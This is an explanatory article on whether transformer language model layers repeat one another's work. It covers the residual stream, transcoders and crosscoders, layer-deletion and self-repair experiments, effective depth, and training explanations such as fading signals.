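# Repeated computation across the layers of language models, and the cross-layer features meant to expose it

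## Layers, features and what counts as the same operation

A large language model passes text through a stack of layers, and several layers often appear to do the same work. Neighbouring layers strengthen the same signal, and a single internal operation can serve many unrelated prompts. This repetition complicates mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. If ten layers take part in one operation, a layer-by-layer inventory lists it ten times, and any explanation built from that inventory is longer and more tangled than necessary. Researchers have therefore built tools whose units span several layers, so that a repeated operation appears once. The main worry is that these tools may also merge distinct operations, and so omit steps the model actually takes. Whether they do depends on what "the same" means for two components in different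 layers, which is hard to define.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which first split their input into tokens (words or pieces of words). One example input is the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose correct continuation is "Denmark". For simplicity, we assume that each name is one token. Each token starts with a vector called its embedding, and each layer adds to the vector at every token position.

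A layer has two parts, its attention heads and its MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The attention heads move information between positions, so a head working at the final colon can copy something from the position of "Copenhagen". The MLP transforms each position on its own. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original size. The same MLP runs at every position, so a layer that treats "Zagreb" and "Copenhagen" alike simply reuses one set of weights. Repetition across layers differs from this reuse because separate sets of weights do similar work.

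Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream. After L layers it is

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and $\text{Attn}_k$ and $\text{MLP}_k$ are the vectors that the two parts of layer $k$ put out. Nothing in this formula overwrites anything. The stream at layer 20 still contains, as separate terms of a sum, whatever layers 3 and 11 added.

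Now let a later layer read the stream through a matrix $W$. Matrix multiplication distributes over addition, so

$$W h_L = W h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(W\,\text{Attn}_k + W\,\text{MLP}_k\right)$$

and the later layer receives a contribution from every earlier layer directly, without any need for the layers in between to pass it on. Elhage and colleagues multiply the matrix by which an early layer writes with the matrix by which a later one reads, and call the product a virtual weight. It measures how strongly the later layer responds to what the earlier one wrote, whether the two are neighbours or forty layers apart.

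Real models normalise the stream before each layer reads it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) leaves this step out of the formula because, for any one input, it is close to a fixed rescaling. Information stays in the stream only until some layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain neurons and heads do this by reading a direction and writing its negative.

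If layer 3 writes a vector that stands for "Copenhagen" to the residual stream, layer 30 can respond to it. Repetition is therefore a little puzzling, since there is no obvious reason for another layer to write the same thing again. It is also easy to miscount, since "Copenhagen" will be present in the stream at layers 4, 5 and 6 even if only layer 3 wrote it.

### Features and the tools that extract them

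Single neurons represent a concept like "Copenhagen" poorly, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore work with features, which are learned units that are each active on few inputs and at best stand for one recognisable concept or operation. A feature's activation on a given token is a number that is usually zero. A good Copenhagen feature would have a large activation at the city's name and perhaps also in a sentence about its harbour.

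Superposition is the usual explanation for why single neurons respond to several unrelated features. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ perpendicular directions but for far more that are nearly perpendicular, so a model can represent more features than it has neurons or dimensions if the features overlap somewhat. The limited size of the residual stream creates considerable pressure for such overlap. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, with the typical four MLP neurons per stream dimension in each layer, the neurons before that point outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large models, and Barez and colleagues note that neurons can respond to unrelated features without it.

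A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to separate overlapping features at one place in the model. It takes the activation vector $h$ at that place, computes feature activations $z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}h + b_{enc})$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and rebuilds the vector as $W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$. Training minimises the error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the size of $z$, which pushes most activations to zero. Each feature thus has an encoder (the weights that compute its activation from $h$) and a decoder (the weights that determine what it adds to the rebuilt vector). According to Barez and colleagues, SAEs that differ only in their random seed often share fewer than half of their features. This makes it harder to find repeated computation by training one SAE per layer and matching features between layers, because separately trained SAEs would not fully match even at the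 same layer.

A per-layer transcoder (PLT) has the same form but a different target. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained theirs to predict an MLP's output from that MLP's input, with the loss

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's prediction and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty.

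The change of target matters for anyone who wants to study computation. SAEs can describe the activations before an MLP and after it, but between the two descriptions lies the MLP itself, and the connection between a feature before and a feature after depends on which neurons happen to be active on the prompt at hand. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that, on one input, helps to activate some feature after the MLP. With SAEs alone one cannot tell whether English surnames would do it too, or whether Polish surnames always do. In a transcoder the nonlinearity sits inside the features. The contribution of an earlier feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ at the same token, by the direct route through the stream, is then simply

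$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

the activation of the earlier feature times the dot product of its decoder $d_i$ with the later feature's encoder $e_j$. The activation changes from prompt to prompt. The dot product does not, and so it says something about how the layers treat inputs in general. The gain cost little in readability: in a blind rating of 50 random features each from Pythia-410M, a small open model, the raters found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features.

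A transcoder may not accurately reflect the MLP it imitates. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found that in late layers, roughly half or more of all feature activations come from features that nearly duplicate a single neuron. The remaining features vary more between training runs and poorly match how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input. Similarities or differences between transcoder features in different layers may therefore be due more to the transcoders than to the model.

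### Three criteria of sameness

Suppose a feature in layer 3 and another in layer 8 both seem to concern Copenhagen. We could call them the same feature because they write the same direction into the residual stream. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, find this criterion in earlier work by Yun and colleagues, who fitted one dictionary of directions to all layers together. We could also call them the same because they are active on the same inputs, regardless of which directions they write. Lindsey and colleagues use this second criterion for their crosscoder, a dictionary trained on several layers at once.

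One can also ask whether the two compute the same function, meaning that they would return the same output if given the same vector, whatever vectors they actually receive. Work on attention heads already uses a similar criterion. Barez and colleagues define an induction head as any head, in any layer, that follows a copying rule of finding an earlier occurrence of the present token and raising the probability of whatever followed it.

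These criteria can conflict, as a toy model shows. Let $c$, $a$, $d$ and $k$ be perpendicular unit vectors for "Copenhagen", "Aarhus" (another Danish city), "Denmark" and "is a capital". A feature in layer 3 computes $\text{ReLU}(c \cdot x)\,d$, so it writes "Denmark" wherever the stream $x$ contains "Copenhagen". An attention head in layer 5 copies $c$ from the word "Copenhagen" to the final colon. The table compares four other features with the one in layer 3.

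| Feature | Same direction written? | Active on the same inputs? | Same function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aarhus lookup, layer 4: $\text{ReLU}(a \cdot x)\,d$ | yes | no | no |
| Capital marker, layer 4: $\text{ReLU}(c \cdot x)\,k$ | no | yes | no |
| Denmark booster, layer 4: $\text{ReLU}(d \cdot x)\,d$ | yes | yes, on texts where only "Copenhagen" brings in $d$ | no |
| Late lookup, layer 8: $\text{ReLU}(c \cdot x)\,d$ | yes | no, it is also active at the colon | yes |

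The Denmark booster passes the test of direction and, on the right sample of texts, the test of activity, but it only strengthens an existing answer and doesn't look anything up. The agreement on activity breaks down when the sample includes texts that contain the word "Denmark", so a verdict based on activity is always relative to some body of text. The late lookup has the opposite problem. Its weights are identical to those in layer 3, but by layer 8 attention has put $c$ in a place where there was none at layer 3.

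In real models too, Lindsey and colleagues found that most of their crosscoder features point in noticeably different directions at different layers, even where the features stay strong.

No criterion suits every purpose. Activity is easy to measure over a large body of text. Function is closest to what people usually mean by "operation", but it is the hardest to check because it covers vectors that a component may never receive.

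### What can look like repetition

The least interesting case is persistence. If layer 1 writes $c$ at strength 2 and later layers add nothing along $c$, the stream still holds $2c$ at layer 10. No layer has repeated the computation, but describing the stream separately at each layer counts $c$ again each time. Lindsey and colleagues sketch a case in which two features last through five layers and a third, formed from them, is present in the last three. Separate SAEs for each layer would list 13 features (ten plus three) instead of three. A PLT is less prone to this miscount because it predicts only what each MLP adds.

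In an amplification chain, each later layer adds to what the earlier layers wrote. Layer 1 writes $2c$, layer 2 reads the strength of $c$ and adds half as much again, and layer 3 does the same, so the strength goes from 2 to 3 to 4.5. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use "amplification" in *Circuit Tracing* for this pattern, in which many similar features activate one another in sequence.

A feature may also grow because several layers compute it jointly, which is called cross-layer superposition. Suppose layers 1, 2 and 3 each read the embedding of the word "Copenhagen" and each add $1.5c$. The feature's strength after each layer is now 1.5, 3 and 4.5, and no layer depends on another. Lindsey and colleagues describe neighbouring layers as "almost parallel branches", with one extra connection from the earlier to the later. If layer 2 hardly reads the directions that layer 1 writes to,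 its output is about the same as if the two ran in parallel, and together they act as one wider layer.

The chain and the joint computation look nearly the same from outside, because in both $c$ builds up over three layers and ends at 4.5. Lindsey and colleagues observed this kind of gradual growth and declined to say which it was. Intervening on the model can help tell them apart, but only at the right layer. Deleting layer 2's contribution leaves a strength of 3 in both cases. Deleting layer 1's contribution leaves 3 when the layers work in parallel but 0 in the chain, because the later layers then have nothing to amplify.

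A second copy of an operation may also act on new inputs, as the late lookup in the table does. At each token position the stream passes through each layer once, so a lookup in layer 3 cannot act on a city that the model identifies only at layer 10. Suppose a prompt mentions "the city with the Little Mermaid statue" and never names it. If the direction for Copenhagen first appears at layer 10, the model needs another set of weights in a later layer to turn it into Denmark by the same lookup. This hypothetical case shows why a shared function is not enough reason to merge the two lookups into one feature. A single feature placed at layer 3 would have nothing to respond to, and deleting the early lookup would not affect the late one.

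In a multi-step circuit, unlike all of these, a later layer needs an intermediate result that an earlier layer produced. For example, one layer writes $c$, and a later layer writes $d$ by combining $c$ with a signal that the prompt calls for a country. Deleting the first step disables the second, as it does in an amplification chain, so deletion alone can't distinguish the two, but strengthening the first step can. If layer 1 of the amplification chain wrote $4.5c$ from the start, layers 2 and 3 would be unnecessary. In the multi-step circuit, the later layer would still be needed, because no multiple of $c$ equals $d$.

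Some intermediate steps are unavoidable as a matter of arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues show this with what they call a parallelogram constraint. Consider a unit that adds up one contribution from a city and one from a country and is active when the sum $s$ exceeds a threshold (zero or higher). Someone would like it to detect any capital that stands beside its own country. The sums satisfy

$$s(\text{Zagreb, Croatia}) + s(\text{Copenhagen, Denmark}) = s(\text{Zagreb, Denmark}) + s(\text{Copenhagen, Croatia})$$

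because both sides add up the same four contributions. If both terms on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right must exceed it too, and the unit is active for a mismatched pair. A general detector therefore needs something earlier to build on, for instance a unit for the pair Copenhagen and Denmark alone. Ameisen and colleagues make the argument about addition, where a unit for "the sum is 5" that is active for 1+4 and 2+3 must also be active for 1+3 or 2+4. A description that merged these steps into one would credit a single unit with something that it cannot compute.

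The same path through a model can involve both lookup and amplification. On the Zagreb prompt, Ameisen and colleagues saw Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature. Copenhagen and Denmark features then continued to strengthen each other.

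## Evidence that layers repeat one another's work

Researchers can test for repetition by removing a layer and measuring how much worse the model performs. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so they can remove one by passing the stream to the next layer unchanged. If another layer does the same work, performance should drop only slightly.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Researchers first ran layer-deletion experiments on image-recognition networks that have the same additive connections as transformers. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose, Furman and colleagues repeated one of these experiments on transformers, deleting one layer at a time. Only the first layer was crucial; deleting any other raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) almost imperceptibly.

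In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 models (12 to 48 layers) and four Pythia models (24 or 32 layers). On a million tokens of ordinary text, the altered models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy. The first layer was again the exception, as models without it spread their predictions thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in the Pythia models, but not in the GPT-2 models.

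Swapping neighbouring layers in the middle of the stack did less harm than deleting layers there. If layer 11 runs before layer 10, it cannot use layer 10's output, so neighbouring middle layers evidently do not depend on each other's results on most tokens. This makes it unlikely that direct neighbours usually form a multi-step circuit. The swaps do not distinguish joint computation from an amplification chain, because two layers that each multiply a signal by 1.5 also give the same result in either order.

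Deeper models withstood the changes better, partly because one layer is a smaller share of the stack, a twelfth in the smallest GPT-2 model and a forty-eighth in the largest. Lad and colleagues also suspect that GPT-2 did better than Pythia because its layers are smaller and because it was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and probably increases redundancy.

Other researchers removed many layers at once to make models cheaper to run. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) report that Gromov and colleagues removed half of a network's layers with little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Performance on mathematics fell more. *Llama SLayer 8B* (2024) reports that after layers were deleted or inserted, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B still gave usable scores on multiple-choice tests, but their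 accuracy fell to zero on GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and HumanEval (programming tasks).

Deleting layers can reduce a model's mathematics score to zero even if those layers didn't perform the mathematics, because small errors accumulate over a long solution. A multiple-choice answer requires one correct token, while a worked solution may require a hundred. If the deletion gives each token an independent 5% chance of changing, and any change spoils the solution, only $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, of hundred-token solutions would remain correct.

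### What a removable layer may be doing

Repetition is only one of several possible reasons why deleting a layer does little harm on average. The layer may instead matter a great deal, but only on rare inputs. If it is essential for only one token in a thousand, deleting it lowers average accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point, even though no other layer can replace it.

Removing a layer may also have little effect because the layer makes only a small update of its own. Suppose 50 layers each write a direction perpendicular to all the others, and each supplies 2% of the evidence for the answer. Removing one layer removes only 2% of the evidence, about as small a loss as one would expect from removing a copy, even though no two of these layers do the same thing.

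A deletion test can also miss repetition, because a repeated operation may be indispensable. In the earlier example of joint computation, three layers each add $1.5c$ to the stream, for a total strength of 4.5. If a later feature needs a strength of at least 4 to become active, deleting any one of the three layers disables it. The test would then rate all three layers as essential, even though they do the same job.

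### How Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 use their depth

Csordás and colleagues looked inside the model after a deletion as well as at its output. They skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and in Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion. Let $h_l$ be the stream that enters layer $l$ in a normal run, and $\bar h_l$ the same stream in a run without some earlier layer. For each later layer they computed

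$$\frac{\|(h_{l+1}-h_l)-(\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\|}{\|h_{l+1}-h_l\|}$$

which is the change in what layer $l$ adds, relative to what it normally adds. A value of 0 means that layer $l$ adds exactly what it did before. A value of 1 means that the change is as large as the usual addition. They took the maximum over all tokens and prompts, on the grounds that some late layers may matter only rarely. Their main results come from Llama 3.1 70B on ten GSM8K problems, and they report effects on layers and output probabilities rather than on the number of problems solved.

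Skipping a layer in the first half of the model often changed what later layers added. Skipping one in the second half hardly affected the later layers, but it changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping one in the first half did.

Csordás and colleagues also tested how much each layer matters for later tokens by skipping it only up to a certain token and measuring the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half had barely any effect on those tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top. From about the midpoint, applying the model's own output matrix to the residual stream, a technique known as the logit lens, gives predictions that come closer and closer to the final ones. The researchers conclude that the second half mostly refines the prediction for the current token through important but largely independent computations.

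This fits both several layers working in parallel as one wider layer and an amplification chain with small steps. If each layer strengthens a signal by 5%, skipping one lowers what every later layer adds by $1 - 1/1.05$, or just under 5%, which looks like near-independence on a scale from 0 to 1. With steps of 50%, as in the toy chain of the previous section, the drop would be a third.

There is some evidence that later layers repeat the work of earlier ones. The cosine between a layer's addition to the residual stream and the stream itself is positive when the addition strengthens what is already there and negative when it erases it. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine was mostly negative in the first half of the layers and turned positive around the middle, where the additions also became smaller relative to the stream. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is crude, because it misses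 new features that a layer writes while strengthening or erasing old ones.

If models built long sequences of intermediate results, they should use late layers more on harder problems. Csordás and colleagues tested this on factual questions with different numbers of reasoning steps and on mathematics problems of different difficulty, using 20 examples at each level. They found no increase in late-layer use, and they do not know how the models solve the harder problems without it.

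Qwen 3 32B was the exception. Its early layers seemed to accumulate information without building on one another's results from earlier tokens, and integration across tokens started only around layer 40. The findings may therefore not apply to other model families. The extra layers still have some value, since depth predicted benchmark scores across 132 open models even after Csordás and colleagues controlled for width.

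*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extended this kind of measurement to Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained to follow instructions or to reason at length. It too calls for ways to make models use their full depth, and it describes better validated measures as important future work.

### Effective depth as a single number

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, condense the similarity between layers into one number. They ran 10,000 passages of text through each of 16 models and averaged the stream over the tokens of each passage. They then compared layers by centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score between 0 and 1 that is high when two layers arrange the passages in the same way relative to one another. With $m$ as the mean CKA over all pairs of different layers, one can write their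 formula for the effective depth of a model with $L$ layers as

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L}{1 + (L-1)\,m}$$

It equals 1 if, by CKA, the stream is the same at every layer, and $L$ if no two layers have any similarity.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and an effective depth of 1.47. Effective depth can be below 2 even when every layer does something different, so this value does not show that the model uses one or two layers and wastes the rest. If the layers' updates are equally strong and uncorrelated, the streams after layers $i$ and $j$ (with $i<j$) have a similarity of $i/j$, because earlier updates stay in the stream. With three layers, the pairs have similarities of $\frac{1}{2}$, $\frac{1}{3}$ and $\frac{2}{3}$, so $m = \frac{1}{2}$ and the effective depth is $3/(1 + 2 \times \frac{1}{2}) = 1.5$. For $L$ such layers, it is $2L/(L+1)$, which is always below 2.

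For 32 layers the reference value is 1.94, so Llama's 1.47 is 24% below it. Uncorrelated updates correspond to an average similarity $m$ of exactly 0.5 between layers, and Llama's value corresponds to about 0.67. Llama's layers are more alike than accumulation alone would make them, but the difference is much smaller than one would expect from "1.47 out of 32". Fifteen of the 16 models fell below the reference, by 21–44%.

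Gahtan and colleagues tested several possible causes of this gap. They first adjusted the reference to match each model's actual update sizes and to account for the initial embedding that persists in the residual stream, but all 16 models still fell below it. When they also included the measured similarity between updates, the gap reversed. Correlated updates therefore explain most of the gap, and this is the closest effective depth comes to providing evidence of repetition.

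The first token can also distort an average over tokens, because Llama's residual stream grows to about 310 times its usual size there. Excluding that position raised the gap in Llama from 24% to 41%. Gemma 3 12B, the only model above the reference, fell below it under every control of this type.

A low effective depth is, on its own, weak evidence that layers repeat one another's work. Untrained Llama 3.1 8B has an effective depth of about 1.1, lower than the trained model's, even though it has learned no operation that it could repeat. A low value therefore mostly reflects the fact that layers add to a common stream.

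CKA also does not compare the directions in which layers write. Two layers with correlated updates respond to the same differences between passages, which is close to the criterion of being active on the same inputs. But they may still write unrelated vectors and compute different functions. Each layer's influence on effective depth was also a poor guide when Gahtan and colleagues used it to choose which layers to remove.

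### Self-repair

Deletion experiments are further complicated because the rest of the model responds to the damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) prompted Chinchilla 7B with text such as the start of a sentence about which sport Honus Wagner played. They then ablated one attention layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. After they ablated layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the model's preferred answer than it had in the intact model, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. The model was trained without dropout, so it had not been trained with parts missing.

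Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, its logit. A head's direct effect (DE) is the part of the correct token's logit that comes straight from the head's own output. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

as the difference between the change that actually occurs and the change one would expect from losing the head's direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 disappears and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

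On average over a million tokens, Pythia-1B partly compensated for the removal of many individual attention heads, an effect called self-repair. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

Self-repair looks like strong evidence that layers keep spare copies of one another's work, but much of it has other causes. One is normalisation. Before the final prediction the model divides the stream by a scale $S$, which is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the scale falls to some smaller $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more. For a head that affects only the final prediction, Rushing and Nanda derive

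$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If the correct token has a logit of 15, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$. This drop is 0.29 smaller than the head's direct effect, and the difference counts as self-repair even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the self-repair they observed to normalisation.

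Some of the remaining recovery after an ablation comes from components that work against the answer. In Chinchilla 7B, late MLPs lower the score of the leading token, and they lower it less when an attention layer that supported it is ablated. This weaker opposition does not mean that the MLPs have taken over the ablated layer's work. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the opposition is already present in the intact model and that ablation only weakens it. One of its tests used sentences such as "When Anna and Tom met, Tom gave the keys to", where the model should supply "Anna". All seven heads that followed the paper's proposed rule worked against the correct answer.

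A component acts like a backup copy when it increases its support for the answer after other components are removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates this increase from the effects of weakened opposition and normalisation. When ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, increased support accounted for 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of total self-repair. When twenty or more were removed, it contributed at least twice as much as weakened opposition. Some self-repair therefore seems to come from genuine backup, although the share probably depends on the heads and the task.

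Whatever its cause, self-repair makes ablation understate a component's importance. In the example with the single head, ablation alone would put the head's contribution at 0.2, when it supplied 0.5. If a component has a complete backup, ablating it shows no effect at all. For example, if one head writes "Denmark" and a second would write it only if the first did not, removing either leaves the answer intact, so each seems useless, but removing both loses the answer. McGrath and colleagues found that ablation showed smaller effects than the direct measure for most prompts and layers. They had expected larger ones, since removing a layer should also break whatever relies on it.

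Self-repair is compatible with the finding that late layers in Llama 3.1 barely respond to one another. Csordás and colleagues compared everything a layer adds to the residual stream, whereas self-repair concerns the logit of a single token. A layer can change that logit considerably by changing a small part of its output.

### One block used several times

If layers repeat one operation, a model should perform almost as well when all its layers share one set of weights. Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, tested this on tabular models, transformers that read a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows. They trained a small model with six separate layers, another with one layer, and a third that applied its one layer six times.

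The looped model performed almost identically to the six-layer one on two collections of classification tasks, with about 20% as many parameters (750,154 against 3,717,514). It saved no computation, and training took slightly longer (68.8 hours against 62.3). The model that used its single layer only once did clearly worse. In this setting, then, the model needed several steps but not different weights for each.

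This result does not show that the six separate layers had all learned the same operation, because training may produce a different solution when a layer must be reused. Scale is another limitation, since both models were small and performed worse than the best tabular models.

A more direct test is to repeat a layer in a trained model. Balef and colleagues did this in six tabular models, and two improved slightly when certain layers ran twice. One would expect this if those layers refine the same result step by step. According to Balef and colleagues' summary of *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2025), Sun and colleagues found that language models could skip some middle layers without catastrophic failure, but repeating a single layer severely degraded performance. Middle layers in language models are therefore unlikely to be interchangeable copies, even where the model can do without one.

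Looped language models exist, and Balef and colleagues cite several studies in which looping blocks improved performance without adding layers. Csordás and colleagues got mixed results when they compared a standard transformer with MoEUT, a model that shares weights between layers, on arithmetic problems written as text. Each model had 244 million parameters. On a test with longer multiplication and division problems, MoEUT reached 36% accuracy and the standard transformer 41%. When the models were trained to predict only the answers, not the questions, MoEUT reached 63% and the standard transformer 48%.

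Sharing weights lowered performance by five percentage points under one training objective and raised it by fifteen under the other. MoEUT is an imperfect test of repetition in any case, because it is a mixture-of-experts model. It selects among several sub-blocks as it runs, so two passes through the shared weights may perform different operations.

### Stages of inference

Layers also differ systematically with depth, which limits how far repetition can extend. Lad and colleagues explain their deletion results by proposing that language models pass through four stages.

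| Stage | Supposed work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization (first layers) | Joins neighbouring tokens into words and names | Deletion does the most damage; attention favours the previous five tokens |
| Feature engineering (up to about the middle) | Builds up features of the text | The logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction, while other probes find more and more information |
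| Prediction ensembling (after the middle) | Turns features into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear; predictions move towards the final one |
| Residual sharpening (last layers) | Removes features that would add noise to the prediction | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

Two of these stages fit the idea of repetition better than the others. During feature engineering, several layers may gradually improve the same representation. During ensembling, many components may raise the probability of the same token, so removing one has little effect. No other layer can substitute for the first, however. In Pythia models, its MLP receives only the embedding of the current token, so Lad and colleagues regard it as an extension of the embedding.

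The stages remain a hypothesis. Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, that several stages can run at once, and that particular kinds of token may progress through them differently. Still, Csordás and colleagues used different measurements and found a sharp change near the middle of much larger models. Balef and colleagues also found stages in tabular models, although predictions form earlier in those models and the last layer matters less.

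Csordás and colleagues tested whether a deeper model adds new stages of computation or stretches the old ones. They trained a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B, and measured how well each map predicted the larger model's residual stream. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. For example, a layer a third of the way up the small model best predicted one about a third of the way up the large model. If the large model used its additional layers for something new, the small model should predict those layers badly. The result suggests instead that the large model spreads similar work over more, smaller steps. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and it doesn't show whether the layers within a stage repeat an operation or each do part of it.

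## Why training might produce repetition

Training rewards a language model for predicting the next token and often adds a small penalty on large weights. Neither favours finishing a computation in as few layers as possible, so repetition can persist as long as it does no harm. But this doesn't explain why repetition arises. Signals may fade as the residual stream grows, so that later layers have to renew them. A computation may also need more neurons than one layer has, training may favour many small corrections over one large one, or the model may need the same fact at two different depths. These explanations can all be true, and they predict different kinds of repetition.

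### Signals that fade

A model normalises the residual stream to a standard length before each layer reads it, so how strongly a later layer receives a signal depends on the signal's share of the stream, not on its absolute size. If layer 1 writes the direction for "Copenhagen" at size 10 into a stream of length 100, the signal's share is 10%. If the stream then grows by 10% per layer, its length is about 259 ten layers later. The signal still has size 10, so its share has fallen to 3.9%, about 39% of its original share ($1/1.1^{10}$).

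To hold its share, the signal has to grow as fast as the stream. If the stream grows 10% per layer, a signal of size 10 must gain 1 at the next layer, 1.1 at the layer after that, and so on, reaching 25.9 after ten layers. These repeated increases form an amplification chain. Weaker amplification slows the loss of share but doesn't stop it. If the stream grows by a factor $g$ per layer and each layer multiplies the signal by $a$, the signal keeps $(a/g)^n$ of its share after $n$ layers. With 5% amplification and 10% stream growth, it would keep about 63% of its share over ten layers.

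The stream grows in many real models. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass*, ran dozens of prompts through GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers. Between layers 5 and 41, the stream's length increased by about 4.5% per layer. At that rate, a signal that only one layer writes would keep 64% of its share after ten layers and 21% after all 36. Ameisen and colleagues observed similar growth in their 18-layer research model. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, report that activations in the stream accelerate and become denser with depth. In some models from EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, the length instead fell, which surprised Heimersheim and Turner.

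One conjecture is that the growth of the residual stream across layers helps a model discard old information. To erase an old signal, a layer would have to write its negative at the right size, which is hard because the layer receives the stream only after normalisation has removed its length. It is easier to write all new information a few per cent larger, so that it outweighs the old. The token that marks the start of a text is an exception. The stream there is always the same, so a layer could learn its length and erase signals exactly, and the length does follow a quite different curve at that position.

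If old signals fade in this way, layers have to amplify whatever the model still needs later. In the discussion of the post, Heimersheim thought it plausible that models learn a few amplification circuits to do this, but called this an intuition. Ameisen and colleagues go further and write that a model must amplify information in many layers to keep it readable.

In the example with 10% growth, a feature ten layers later could respond to the faded signal without any amplification in between if its encoder weights were 2.6 times as large. But larger weights also magnify everything that overlaps with the signal. If those other signals have grown with the stream, the faded one is still 2.6 times weaker relative to them than it was ten layers earlier. An MLP that amplifies the signal early, while it is still clear, can use its nonlinearity to cut off weak interference and strengthen only the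 signal.

Layers could lengthen the stream by amplifying old signals or by writing new ones. The two cases differ in the direction of the updates, and so in how large the updates must be. To lengthen the stream by 4.5%, an update that points along it needs to be only 4.5% as long as the stream, while a perpendicular update needs to be about 30% as long, because $\sqrt{1+0.3^2} \approx 1.044$. In GPT2-XL, Heimersheim and Turner found that the attention and MLP outputs were much too small to explain the growth if they were uncorrelated with the stream. These outputs must therefore point partly along the existing stream, as expected from amplification. However, a single constant direction that grows on every input would have the same effect. Amplification also fits Llama 3.1 70B less well, since Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the first half of the model mostly worked against the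 existing stream.

Part of the growth comes from the weights themselves. When Heimersheim and Turner fed random vectors of a standard length into the MLPs, the outputs grew from layer 30 to layer 43 at about the same rate as on real text. Growth also occurs in the OPT models, even though their training penalised large weights. This doesn't necessarily mean that the growth is useful, because training often exempts the normalisation parameters from the penalty, and these parameters can also enlarge the activations.

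Causation could also run the other way, with layers amplifying signals for some other reason and the stream growing as a result. Comparing models would help settle this. If fading causes the repetition, amplification chains should be long in models whose stream grows quickly and rare in models whose stream shrinks. Chains of equal length in both would count against fading as the cause.

### Work that several layers share

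A model often has more layers than a computation has steps. Getting from "Copenhagen" to "Denmark" takes a single lookup, which an 18-layer model could perform at many different layers. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that cross-layer superposition may be quite natural in such cases, with a one-step circuit split between two layers.

The way training assigns work makes such a split more likely. Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which measures how the loss responds to small changes. Let $h_l$ be the stream that enters layer $l$. The chain rule connects the gradients at neighbouring layers:

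$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_l} = (I + J_l)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_{l+1}}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and the matrix $J_l$ describes how the output of layer $l$ responds to its input. If this response is weak, $J_l$ is close to zero and the two gradients are nearly equal. Two neurons in neighbouring layers that respond to the same inputs then receive almost the same corrections. If the model needs more support for "Denmark", both neurons shift towards providing it. The correction disappears once their combined support is enough, so this process doesn't push either layer to provide all of it.

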